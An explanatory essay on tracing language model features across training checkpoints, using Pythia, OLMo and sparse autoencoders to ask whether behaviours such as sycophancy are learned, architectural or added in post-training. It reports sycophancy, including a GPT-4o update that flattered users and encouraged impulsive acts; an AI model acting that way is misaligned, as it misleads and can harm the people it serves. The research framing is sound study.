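# Feature emergence across training checkpoints as evidence that language model behaviour is learned

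## Checkpoints, features and the question of where a behaviour comes from

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Its behaviour depends on its weights, millions or billions of numbers that start out random and that training adjusts in many small steps. Companies usually publish the finished weights or nothing. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra remarks that even companies that grant some internal access rarely share checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. A few open projects publish them, which lets researchers track when a given part of a model's internal structure forms.

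If the structure behind a behaviour grows gradually during training, and grows differently on different data, then the model presumably learned the behaviour from that data rather than getting it from the network's design or a late round of tuning. How strong this inference is depends on what the published checkpoints contain and what the rival explanations are.

### Stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses nearly all of the data. The model predicts each next token in text such as web pages, papers and code, and after every batch an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next tokens more probable. Each adjustment is called a step. The result is a base model, which continues text and has no special disposition to answer anyone. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) put questions to base models in *Don't Blame The Preferences* and had to filter out replies in which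 the model went on to make up further questions.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training on example prompts with good replies. Preference training then uses pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the weights to make the preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected one. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a separate model to score replies and then trains the assistant to produce replies that score well. Some pipelines add reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems.

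Between pretraining and post-training there is often a mid-training stage, on a smaller and more carefully chosen mix of data. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe the stages for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2): up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of mid-training aimed at code, mathematics and general knowledge, and, for the 7-billion-parameter model, another 50 billion of long documents. They deliberately included instruction data and worked reasoning in the mid-training mix to prepare the models for post-training. The finished OLMo 3 base model has therefore already trained on a good deal of assistant-like text, so finding a behaviour in it doesn't show that the behaviour came from ordinary web pages.

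### What the checkpoint suites contain

A checkpoint, or snapshot, is a saved copy of the weights at one moment of training. It is a complete working model, so a researcher can load it, prompt it and inspect its internals exactly as with the final version. A checkpoint suite is a set of models that come with many checkpoints.

Much of this work relies on Pythia, a suite of models from the research group EleutherAI (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023). The suite includes eight sizes of model, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text. A second set of eight was trained on a version of the Pile without near-duplicates. Each model has 154 checkpoints: one at step 0, which holds the random initial weights; ten at steps doubling from 1 to 512; and one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000. Each step covers 1,024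 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens, and the full run covers about 300 billion.

The doubling schedule puts eleven snapshots into the first 0.4 per cent of the run, which is useful for studying early training. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of how a model's final layer develops, needed closely spaced checkpoints around step 1,000. Its survey of public suites ruled out most of the alternatives because their checkpoints started too late or were too far apart.

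Pythia also controls for differences in training data, because all model sizes within a set trained on the same data in the same order. At step 20,000, for example, the smallest and largest models have processed the same text. Biderman and colleagues released a tool that reconstructs every batch, so researchers who find that a change happened during a particular stretch of training can look up what the model was training on at the time. They also reran the last part of training on altered text to see what would change, which can directly test whether a behaviour depends on the data.

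With only one training run per model size, it is unclear how much of a result is due to chance. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) therefore added 45 runs, using nine new random seeds for each of five sizes between 14 million and 410 million parameters, with the full checkpoint schedule for every run. The seed sets both the initial weights and the composition of the batches, so a difference between two runs of the same size could come from either.

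Pythia consists only of base models, so researchers cannot use its checkpoints to study what SFT or DPO does. For that, they need suites that continue past pretraining.

| Suite | Checkpoints before post-training | Post-training stages with their own checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Step 0 to 143,000, dense before step 1,000 | None |
| OLMo 2 7B | From step 150 or earlier to about 928,000 | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning |
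| OLMo 3 7B | Step 0, then step 1,000 to about 1.41 million, followed by mid-training and long documents | SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, in two separate lines |
| SmolLM3 3B | Every 40,000 steps | SFT, preference training, final model |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | Major intermediate checkpoints | SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO, final alignment |

The two lines of OLMo 3 start from the same base model. One produces an assistant that reasons at length before answering, and the other produces an assistant for plain conversation. *Represented but misread* (2026) also describes a third branch, which applies reinforcement learning to the base model without SFT. Apertus 1.5, an open Swiss model, runs reinforcement learning before DPO, while OLMo runs it after. Comparing them helps separate the effect of a stage from the effect of when it runs. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) gives every post-training stage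 its own repository. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) announces a similar release, with checkpoints from pretraining through reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, another model with public post-training stages, starts from Meta's Llama 3.1, whose pretraining data nobody outside Meta can inspect.

These suites also have gaps. *Learning to Read Out* excluded OLMo 3 because the suite has no pretraining checkpoints between steps 0 and 1,000. An OLMo 3 step covers about twice as many tokens as a Pythia step, so this gap spans roughly 4 billion tokens, more than Pythia processes in its first 1,900 steps. Anything that forms in that span can only be dated to "before step 1,000". Post-training checkpoints are sparser still in most releases. With one checkpoint per stage, a researcher can tell that something changed during SFT, but not when or how abruptly. OLMo 2 is a partial exception, since *Tracing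 Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) could use six intermediate snapshots of its Instruct model, 60 steps apart.

### Activations, features and circuits

A model's weights stay the same from one prompt to the next, but its activations, the numbers each layer computes for each token, change with the text. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, a layer represents every token as a list of 2,048 numbers. In Quanta Magazine, Saphra gives the example of a single artificial neuron that becomes active just before the model produces French.

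Most neurons are less tidy than that and respond to several things with no obvious connection, so researchers look for patterns across the whole list of activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), defines a feature as a structure in the space of activations that both predicts the presence of some concept and causally affects what the model does with it. In practice the structure is nearly always a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of increases in some activations and decreases in others. A feature for grammatical number would be a direction along which the activations lie far out after "the keys" and near zero after "the key". The causal requirement is hard to meet, and many of the things that papers call features have met only the predictive one.

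A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a common tool for finding features without deciding in advance what to look for. It is a small network that takes an activation vector $h$ and rewrites it as a sum over a large dictionary of directions,

$$h \approx \sum_i z_i\, d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $z_i$ its strength on this token. The standard training objective adds up the error of the reconstruction and a penalty on the total size of the strengths, $\|h-\hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$, with $\hat{h}$ the reconstructed vector. The penalty pushes most of the $z_i$ to zero. Dictionaries four to eight times as long as the activation vector are usual for middle layers, so the 2,048 numbers of the Pythia model would yield some 8,000 to 16,000 features, with only a small fraction active at once. Given "the keys to the cabinet", an SAE might report one feature that is active on plural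 nouns and another on household objects. These labels come from people, or from other models, who look through the texts on which a feature is most active and guess at the common thread. An SAE fits one checkpoint; a crosscoder extends the idea to several.

A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a task. The best-known one completes repeated phrases. It needs two attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in the text. Suppose a text has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway" and now reaches "Mrs" again. The first head has already tagged each token with the identity of the token before it, so "Dalloway" carries the tag "Mrs". The second, called an induction head, uses that tag to locate "Dalloway" and raises its probability as the next word.

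Ablation and steering both test whether a feature or circuit affects a model's behaviour. Ablation removes the feature or circuit and measures how the output changes. With the induction head switched off, for example, the probability of "Dalloway" should fall. Steering adds a direction to the model's activations. A direction for refusal, $v$, is the average activation on prompts the model refuses minus the average on prompts it complies with. Replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha v$ while the model runs makes refusals more likely if the strength $\alpha$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

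Switching off a neuron and steering a model can both mislead. Saphra points out that switching off the supposed French neuron may spoil the model's French only because that neuron has strong connections to everything else. Barez and colleagues similarly object that steering can change a behaviour through a mechanism the model never uses on its own. Training checkpoints allow a further test, because a structure that is responsible for an ability should appear at about the same time as the ability. Saphra describes a model trained to fill in missing words whose grasp of some difficult grammar improved immediately after a certain internal structure formed. This is still a correlation, but checking it across training gives it more chances to fail than checking only the finished model.

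### Three accounts of one behaviour

Sycophancy is a good test case because people disagree about its source. A model is sycophantic when it sides with a user's stated view, or drops an answer under pressure, without new evidence. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies that trace it to pretraining, to instruction tuning and to preference training.

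One account is that the model learned to defer from pretraining data. People often defer to each other in writing. Customer service replies agree with the customer, and forum posters come to agree with whoever sounds most certain. A network predicts such text better if it tracks what the other party believes and what a compliant reply would look like. On this account, the relevant structure should be absent at step 0 and develop as the model trains on such text.

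Another explanation is that the behaviour was there from the start, fixed by the architecture (the arrangement of layers and attention heads) or by the random initial weights. This seems far-fetched for sycophancy, but a milder version is more plausible. Attention gives any claim in the prompt a direct route to the answer, so a network that uses it may tend to repeat claims whatever it trains on. Researchers can inspect the initial weights, since Pythia publishes step 0 and PolyPythias varies the seed. The architecture is harder to test because it never changes during a run, so researchers have to compare models with different architectures. Such models do exist, including Olmo Hybrid, a fully open family that Ai2 introduced in its March 2026 newsletter and that mixes attention with a different type of layer.

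The remaining explanation is that developers added the behaviour late in training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar case. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. The update involved further post-training, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". This wording suggests that the tendency already existed, so the episode is better evidence that post-training can amplify sycophancy than that it can create it.

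In the strongest version of the late account, the behaviour is scripted, which must mean that somebody specified it by writing example replies that display it, rewarding it on purpose, or telling the model in words what to do. GPT-4o's flattery got worse during post-training, but nobody scripted it, and OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy. Evidence that a behaviour arrived in post-training therefore does not show that anyone scripted it.

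Instructing a model through a system prompt is a special case, because it changes the model's behaviour without changing its weights. A system prompt is text that a developer places ahead of the user's message, and the model processes it like any other text. The ability to follow such instructions is still in the weights and was learned in training. Late on the Sunday after the update, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt as a stopgap to curb the flattery. On the Monday it began to restore the earlier version of the model, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also lists training techniques and system prompts as separate things to refine.

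Changing the system prompt therefore does not change the model's weights, and snapshots taken before and after the change would be identical. Outsiders may not know a commercial chatbot's prompt, so a scripted instruction could explain almost any of its behaviour, and studying another model's training history cannot rule this out. With open checkpoints, experimenters control the whole input and can leave out the system prompt, as Yao and colleagues did.

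Tracking a feature through a suite of checkpoints gives a timeline of its development. For example, the feature might be absent at step 0, faint at step 1,000, steady from step 20,000, and perhaps stronger again after SFT. Which of the three accounts could such a timeline rule out, and which would be compatible with any timeline?

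## The argument from gradual emergence, premise by premise

Naomi Saphra made the general case for studying training history in *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient in 2023. The title is her name for the habit of explaining a model from its final weights alone. She writes that for centuries Europeans believed a bird raising a cuckoo chick was showing hospitality to an honoured guest. This fitted what people could see at the nest, but it became hard to believe after Darwin studied brood parasites, birds that leave their eggs for others to raise. The host then seemed to have been tricked. Saphra thinks interpretability has the same problem, because without a model's history researchers can't easily tell "a pleasing story from a useful analysis".

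Her possible examples of pleasing stories involve structures that look important in a finished network but aren't. Some may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, and others may be side effects of training that never had a function. For instance, some neurons in image classifiers respond strongly to only one class of picture, such as cats. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that networks perform better when researchers prevent these neurons from developing during training, even though the neurons seem necessary. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) cite later work that identified them as a remnant of early training.

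### Whether a finished model needs a history

One objection is that researchers don't need to know how a model developed if they can examine and alter its parts directly. *Mechanistic?* (2024) points out that researchers can intervene on a neural network in ways they can't on a human brain, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) predicts that such interventions will link particular components to particular capacities. If switching off a component removes an ability, it may not matter how the component formed. Daniel Murfet takes a position in between. Commenting on *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, a research agenda he wrote with Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023), he guessed that a model at the moment a structure forms already contains the information needed to understand that structure, so nobody has to replay training step by step.

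Saphra concedes part of this. People knew that hearts pump blood long before they knew about evolution, and she accepts that researchers can establish simple facts about a trained model, such as which neurons respond to what, without knowing its training history. She also insists that causal claims require interventions and that observing training can't replace them, but she objects to intervening only at the end of training.

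Saphra, in *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, explains the complaint with another bird. The tawny-flanked prinia lays eggs with markings unique to each female. European scientists took the markings for camouflage, but the naturalist Charles Swynnerton proposed that they help the prinia recognise eggs that cuckoo finches slip into its nest. The camouflage theory rested on looking at eggs. The evidence for Swynnerton's theory is more varied: the parasite's favourite hosts have more individually distinctive markings than other birds, markings are more elaborate on continents where parasitism is older, and a host species that spreads to an island without parasites gradually loses them. Saphra sorts evidence about networks in the same way, into observations, correlations across many models, and interventions. Researchers can gather each kind from finished models or during training.

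Her test case is the set of attention heads that formed just before the jump in grammar in BERT, the model trained to fill in missing words. Each head follows one grammatical relation, such as the one from a verb to its object. Researchers had noticed these heads in finished models and found that removing them did more damage than removing others. Saphra argues that, as with the supposed French neuron, this could happen even if the heads were vestigial, because the model might have developed a better method while the old heads stayed connected to everything else. Researchers could also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a structure that does nothing in the finished model but may have been necessary for learning a useful one. Across 25 independently trained models, Saphra and her colleagues found no significant correlation between the strength of this attention pattern and how well the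 model handled grammar.

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, then followed the pattern through training. It appeared abruptly about 20,000 steps in, shortly before the improvement in grammar. To find out whether the first change was necessary for the second, they trained further models with an extra term in the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

$$L = L_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} \gamma(x_i, x_j).$$

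The sum runs over pairs of grammatically linked words, and $\gamma$ is the largest attention weight between the two. A positive $\lambda$ penalises the pattern, and a negative one rewards it. When the penalty stayed on throughout, the pattern never properly formed and the model's grammar remained poor. Suppressing the pattern during training gives much better evidence than pruning a finished model, but the penalty discourages all attention between linked words, including any the model might use for something other than grammar.

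The objection therefore has some force when the question is what a component does, but none when the question is where it came from. Two training runs could in principle end with identical weights even if one acquired a behaviour in pretraining and the other in fine-tuning, and every intervention on the two finished models would then give the same result. Barez and colleagues make a related point about induction heads, the components that complete repeated phrases. Switching one off in the final model shows that this model needs it, but not that its formation caused the ability to develop. Questions of origin need evidence from training. Saphra's warning applies to that evidence too, since researchers can also read a pleasing story into a rising curve.

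### The premises

Written out in full, the inference from a feature's timeline to the origin of a behaviour runs as follows.

1. The feature is absent at step 0.
2. It grows over pretraining.
3. Its growth depends on the training data.
4. The behaviour uses the feature.
5. So the model learned the behaviour from its pretraining data, and neither the architecture nor post-training put it there.

Premise 1 is only as reliable as the method used to detect features. Biderman and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders can produce plausible-looking features from a network with random weights, so any claim that a feature is present or absent at step 0 needs a control.

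Premise 3 has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, different data change something about the feature, such as when it forms or which words it responds to most. On the strong reading, the feature doesn't form without the right kind of data. The conclusion needs something close to the strong reading, because a structure that every dataset produces may still vary in its details between datasets.

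Premise 4 needs its own experiment, since a feature and a behaviour can grow together without either depending on the other. Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, describes a study of how Pythia models interpret ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb". In the smallest model, certain attention heads began attending from "lamb" to "marinated" just as the model began to separate the two senses. To test whether the model depended on these heads, Trott and his co-author disabled them at each checkpoint and compared the result with disabling heads chosen at random. Disabling them made no difference early in training, before the model could distinguish the senses, but impaired performance later. It never removed the ability entirely, especially in larger models, where other heads did similar work.

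Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because premise 4 doesn't specify when the behaviour came to depend on the feature. Suppose a model trained on dialogue develops a feature for what the other speaker believes, and preference training then teaches the model to answer in line with that belief. The feature was absent at step 0, grew in pretraining, depended on dialogue in the data and now drives the sycophantic answers, yet post-training added the sycophancy. For the conclusion to follow, premise 4 has to include the claim that the behaviour already depended on the feature before post-training began. Trott's procedure of ablating at every checkpoint can test this if the base model shows the behaviour at all.

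### Three meanings of "architecturally fixed"

The simplest version of the claim is that a structure is *present at initialisation*, meaning that a network with random weights already has it and training at most strengthens it. A sound measurement at step 0 can refute this.

A structure can also be absent at step 0 and still be bound to form whatever the data. The best example is the attention sink. An attention head gives weights to the tokens so far, and the usual formula, softmax, makes those weights add up to one. A head with nothing relevant to attend to can't give every token zero weight, so it places most of its weight on one fixed token, usually the first, which contributes almost nothing to the output. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports that sinks emerged in small models between training steps 1,000 and 2,000 and then became more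 pronounced. On a timeline, this looks the same as a structure learned from text.

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that for one simple task the sink is unavoidable. The model must output the average of the preceding tokens when a trigger token appears, and zero everywhere else. Write $\alpha_{i,1}$ for the attention that position $i$ pays to the first token. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$, however small, a one-layer softmax model whose worst-case error is low enough must have

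$$\alpha_{i,1} \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

at every non-trigger position, with probability as close to one as desired. The reason is that a head attending to ordinary tokens could output zero only by erasing their content, and it needs that content when the trigger arrives. The theorem makes no assumption about how anyone trained the model. Attention based on ReLU, a function whose outputs needn't add up to one, can do the same task perfectly with no sink.

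Gu and colleagues' experiments support the same conclusion. In their standard model, 18.18 per cent of heads had a sink, meaning they gave the first token more than 0.3 of their attention on average. With a formula that didn't force the weights to add up to one, the share fell to 0.44 per cent on a comparable measure, and the model predicted text about as well. But "whatever the data" is too strong even here. Sinks disappeared when the researchers cut the training text far below the original 5 billion tokens while keeping the number of steps the same. When they replaced the first two tokens of every training sequence with random ones, the sink mostly moved to the second position. It is fairer to say that softmax makes a sink close to inevitable given enough ordinary text, while the data influence where it goes.

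Massive activations, single values that can be thousands of times larger than is typical for their layer, are a less certain case. Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, found none in Pythia at step 0 and mostly smooth growth or an early peak afterwards. They fitted a five-parameter curve to each layer and tried to predict the parameters from architectural details such as depth and the number of attention heads. The predictions were good for the level at which the curve settles ($R^2$ of about 0.85, where 1 is perfect) and nearly useless for the parameter that mainly controls when it peaks (0.06). They conclude that model design governs the phenomenon, but all nine models belong to one family trained on the same corpus, so they could not test whether different training data would change the result.

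The mildest claim is that the architecture makes a structure easy to learn and the data trigger it. In-context learning, the ability to pick up a new association from examples in the prompt, seems to work like this. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) compared transformers with recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sequence one item at a time. When both had the same training sequences, depth and parameter count, only the transformers learned in context, and they needed data in which the same items recur in bursts. The architecture and the data therefore both seem responsible, which is largely compatible with the claim that the model learned the ability from data. Testing for both effects requires at least two architectures and two datasets.

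### Three meanings of "added late"

Post-training might create a *new representation*, a feature that no base checkpoint contains. It might teach the model a *new use of an old representation*, as in the example of the feature for the other speaker's belief. Or it might *change which cases trigger* a feature and behaviour that the base model already has. For example, a model could give way to pressure on 30 out of 100 questions both before and after DPO, but on different questions. Its average would stay the same, so the change would be visible only in an item map, which records how far the model yields on each question.

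People who say that a behaviour comes from post-training often don't specify whether they mean that post-training creates a new representation or puts an old one to a new use. Barez and colleagues write that sycophancy arises primarily during and because of post-training. This would conflict with a timeline of steady growth in pretraining only if they meant a new representation.

The versions make the following predictions for a timeline.

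| Account | Step 0 | During pretraining | With different pretraining data | During post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned in pretraining | Feature absent | Feature and behaviour grow | Both weaken or fail to form if the relevant text is missing | No new feature needed |
| Present at initialisation | Feature present | May strengthen or fade | Still present at step 0 | No particular change |
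| Bound to form | Feature absent | Feature grows | Feature still forms, perhaps at another time | No particular change |
| Easy to learn, triggered by data | Feature absent | Feature grows | Feature fails to form without the trigger | No particular change |
| New representation added late | Feature absent | Feature stays absent | No direct effect | Feature and behaviour appear |
| New use of an old representation | Feature absent | Feature grows, behaviour doesn't | Feature changes | Behaviour appears, feature changes little |
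| Change in triggering cases | Feature absent | Feature and behaviour grow | Both change | Different cases trigger the behaviour |

The table describes pure cases. A real behaviour could easily combine two of them, for example by forming in pretraining and then spreading to new situations during DPO.

### Why a gradual rise settles little

In five of the seven rows the feature is absent at step 0 and then grows during pretraining. A gradual rise is what gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, tends to produce regardless of the cause. In its basic form, each step changes the weights $\theta$ by

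$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t),$$

where $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the loss, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, a small number that sets the step size. Let $s(\theta)$ be any smooth measure of a feature's strength. To a first approximation, one step changes it by

$$s(\theta_{t+1}) - s(\theta_t) \approx -\eta\,\nabla s(\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(\theta_t).$$

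When $\eta$ is small, the feature usually needs many steps to become strong. The loss depends on both the training text and the network that processes it, and the formula doesn't separate their contributions. An attention sink, which softmax makes almost inevitable, therefore builds up over many steps, just as a feature for French does.

Fine-tuning follows the same rule with different text, so a feature that SFT created from nothing would also rise gradually. The rise might look sudden in a suite with a single SFT checkpoint, but saving the model every few steps would probably reveal a curve. The evidence against a new representation added late is the feature's presence *before* post-training, however quickly it formed.

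An abrupt rise doesn't count against learning either. The grammatical attention pattern in BERT formed within a brief window, and few people would conclude that the training text played no part in it. Abruptness can also depend on what one plots. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which many attention heads improved gradually, but their combined effect was a sharp jump in the model's ability. Optimiser settings also matter. In the experiments on attention sinks, lowering the learning rate made the sinks appear later and less strongly.

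### A calculation with invented numbers

A small calculation shows how much each kind of observation contributes. Take three accounts of some feature-driven behaviour: the model learned it from its pretraining data, the feature was bound to form under any data, or post-training added a new representation. Give each a starting probability of one third. The first observation is that the feature rises during pretraining. The second is that its growth shifts when researchers change the pretraining data. By Bayes' rule, the probability of account $A$ after both observations is proportional to

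$$P(A)\times P(\text{rise}\mid A)\times P(\text{shift}\mid A,\text{rise}).$$

All the numbers below are invented.

| Account | Chance of a rise | Chance of a shift, given a rise | Product | Probability after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from pretraining data | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 77% |
| Bound to form | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 19% |
| New representation added late | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 3% |

The chance of a rise under the late account is 0.1 rather than zero because the measurement might pick up a different feature by mistake. After the first observation alone, the probabilities are 47 per cent for learning, 47 per cent for inevitability and 5 per cent for the late account. The rise nearly eliminates the late account but does not separate learning from inevitability, because both made it equally likely. The second observation separates them by a factor of four.

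That factor depends on what counts as a shift. If a change in timing or position is enough, a feature that was bound to form could easily pass the test, as the movable attention sink did. If the chance of such a feature shifting is 0.6 rather than 0.2, the probability of learning falls to 56 per cent and that of inevitability rises to 42 per cent. An experiment that removes the relevant text and checks whether the feature still forms would keep that chance low, and so provide stronger evidence.

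The choice of late account matters even more. Suppose the third account is that post-training taught the model a new use for an old representation. The feature would then have grown in pretraining, from the same data, just as it would if the model had learned the whole behaviour there. This account's two chances become 0.9 and 0.8. With the other figures as in the table, the results are 44 per cent for learning in pretraining, 11 per cent for inevitability and 44 per cent for a new use. More measurements of the feature's growth can't distinguish learning in pretraining from a new use. Researchers would have to test whether the base model already shows the behaviour, and whether it stops when they ablate the feature.

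## What makes a feature the same feature at two checkpoints

Researchers must be able to recognise a feature at every checkpoint to report that it was absent at step 0 and then grew. They can't match features by their numbers in a sparse autoencoder (SAE), because the order is arbitrary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out that shuffling an SAE's features doesn't change what it computes. If feature 512 at step 1,000 responds to plural nouns, feature 512 in a separate SAE for step 2,000 may respond to closing brackets.

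### Same function or same direction

Two features have the same function if they are active on the same text, and the same direction if they have the same output vector. Write $h_j(x)$ for the strength of feature $j$ on token $x$ and $d_j$ for its output vector, scaled to length one. With sums taken over a large sample of tokens, the two similarities are

$$s_{\text{function}} = \frac{\sum_x h_j(x)\,h_k(x)}{\sqrt{\sum_x h_j(x)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_x h_k(x)^2}}, \qquad s_{\text{direction}} = d_j \cdot d_k .$$

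Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that the similarity of two features' directions doesn't constrain how often they are active together, or vice versa, even if both SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly. A feature for plural subjects and one for plural objects could share a single "plural" vector and never be active together. If every plural noun adds two perpendicular vectors to the activations, two features could be active on exactly the same tokens and have a direction similarity of zero.

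That proof concerns two SAEs fitted to one model. Between checkpoints, however, the model changes, and the direction that represents a property may change too, with later layers adapting to the new direction. The following example uses invented numbers to compare a plural-noun feature at each step with its final form.

| Step | Correlation with final firing pattern | Cosine with final direction |
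|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 40,000 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 143,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If a score of 0.5 counts as the same feature, the feature formed by step 1,000, within the first 1 per cent of training, when judged by its function, but between steps 10,000 and 40,000 when judged by its direction. Real features behave similarly. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, followed about 50 long-lasting features in each of two Pythia models. They found that the features' firing patterns were largely settled at step 1,000, when their directions were still little closer to the final ones than random directions would be. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, also found that features' directions drifted long after their meanings had stabilised.

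Matching features by function seems the right way to date when a model learned to tell plural from singular. Direction matters when someone applies a vector from one checkpoint to another. A steering vector from the finished model might do nothing at step 1,000 because the earlier checkpoint represents the same property along a different direction, so its failure is weak evidence that the property is absent.

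Stecher and colleagues ran a similar test in the opposite direction, giving the long-lasting features in the final 160-million-parameter model their output vectors from step 1,000 and changing nothing else. The prediction loss rose by 0.96 nats (natural-log units), about as much as when they removed the features (0.90). They conclude that most of the features' importance comes from the later adjustment of their directions. I think a weaker reading fits equally well, which is that the later layers had also changed, so an old vector would fail in the final model however well it had worked at step 1,000.

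It is also possible to ask whether two features have the same effect on the model's output. Suvorikova and colleagues show that if the rest of the network is roughly linear, with a matrix $J$ taking activations to outputs, then

$$s_{\text{effect}} = s_{\text{function}} \times \cos(Jd_j,\, Jd_k).$$

Features that are never active together therefore can't have similar effects in this sense, however similar their directions are. The same algebra works for two checkpoints if each has its own matrix, so a feature's direction can change a lot between checkpoints while its effect stays the same. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting how many matched pairs pass a test of this kind, as well as how many have similar directions.

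### Separate dictionaries, matched afterwards

The most direct way to track features is to train a new SAE at every checkpoint and look for pairs. Stecher and colleagues did this at seven checkpoints, from step 0 to step 143,000, in four layers of each model. They ran the same 20,000 token positions through every SAE, which gave each feature a profile of 20,000 strengths. For feature $u$ at one checkpoint and $v$ at the next, with profiles $a_u$ and $b_v$, they computed the ordinary correlation

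$$r(u,v) = \frac{\sum_s (a_u(s)-\bar a_u)(b_v(s)-\bar b_v)}{\|a_u-\bar a_u\|\;\|b_v-\bar b_v\|}.$$

The Hungarian algorithm, a standard procedure for optimal pairing, then found the one-to-one assignment with the highest total correlation. Only pairs with $r$ of at least 0.5 counted as matches. A feature counted as having died if it had no match at the next checkpoint, and as having been born if it had none at the previous checkpoint. An unbroken chain of matches formed a lineage.

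The cut-off is especially important here because the algorithm will pair leftover features however badly they fit. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that matching by input weights and matching by output vectors can produce mostly the same pairs even when few of those pairs are close.

When a feature splits, a similarity cut-off can make it look as if the original disappeared and new features emerged. Suppose the SAE at step 10,000 has one feature for plural nouns, while the SAE at step 40,000 divides the same tokens among several narrower features. In Suvorikova and colleagues' model of splitting, each of $n$ equal parts has a similarity of $1/\sqrt{n}$ with the original. With two parts, the similarity is 0.71, so one half is matched to the original and the other looks new. With five parts, it is 0.45, so the original is recorded as disappearing and all five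 parts as new, although the language model may not have changed. Their method avoids this by letting a feature distribute its activity over several counterparts in whatever proportions fit best.

Chains can also drift so far that the first and last features have almost no tokens in common, even though every link passes at 0.5. This can happen when each feature shares only slightly more than half of its tokens with the next. Such drift can be detected by also comparing each feature with its final form, as Stecher and colleagues did for the long-lasting ones.

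More seriously, an SAE's features depend partly on its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on one layer of the finished Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order but different seeds. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights both paired it with the same feature in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By this rule, only 42 per cent of the features were shared. If the SAEs had come from two checkpoints, a researcher using the same rule would have reported that 58 per cent of the features had died, even if the model hadn't changed. For a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B, the shared fraction was 30 per cent.

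A feature can have a clear and accurate label and still have no match in another SAE. One unmatched feature was labelled as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the other SAE had not learned a close equivalent. Even across nine SAEs, about 35 per cent of features appeared in only one.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports less discouraging results. Across 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, a feature reappeared under a new seed about 75 per cent of the time on average, and most features reappeared either almost always or almost never. The unstable features mattered much less for reconstructing activations and predicting text. As a group, they also occupied much the same region of activation space under every seed, so the SAEs seem to have learned different directions within the same space. So when a feature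 disappears between checkpoints, the model may still hold the information.

Unstable features were also rarer, active on about 0.18 per cent of tokens compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones. This could bias studies of how long features last. Stecher and colleagues found that widely active features survived training far more often than narrow ones, but some of that difference could come from the SAEs rather than the model.

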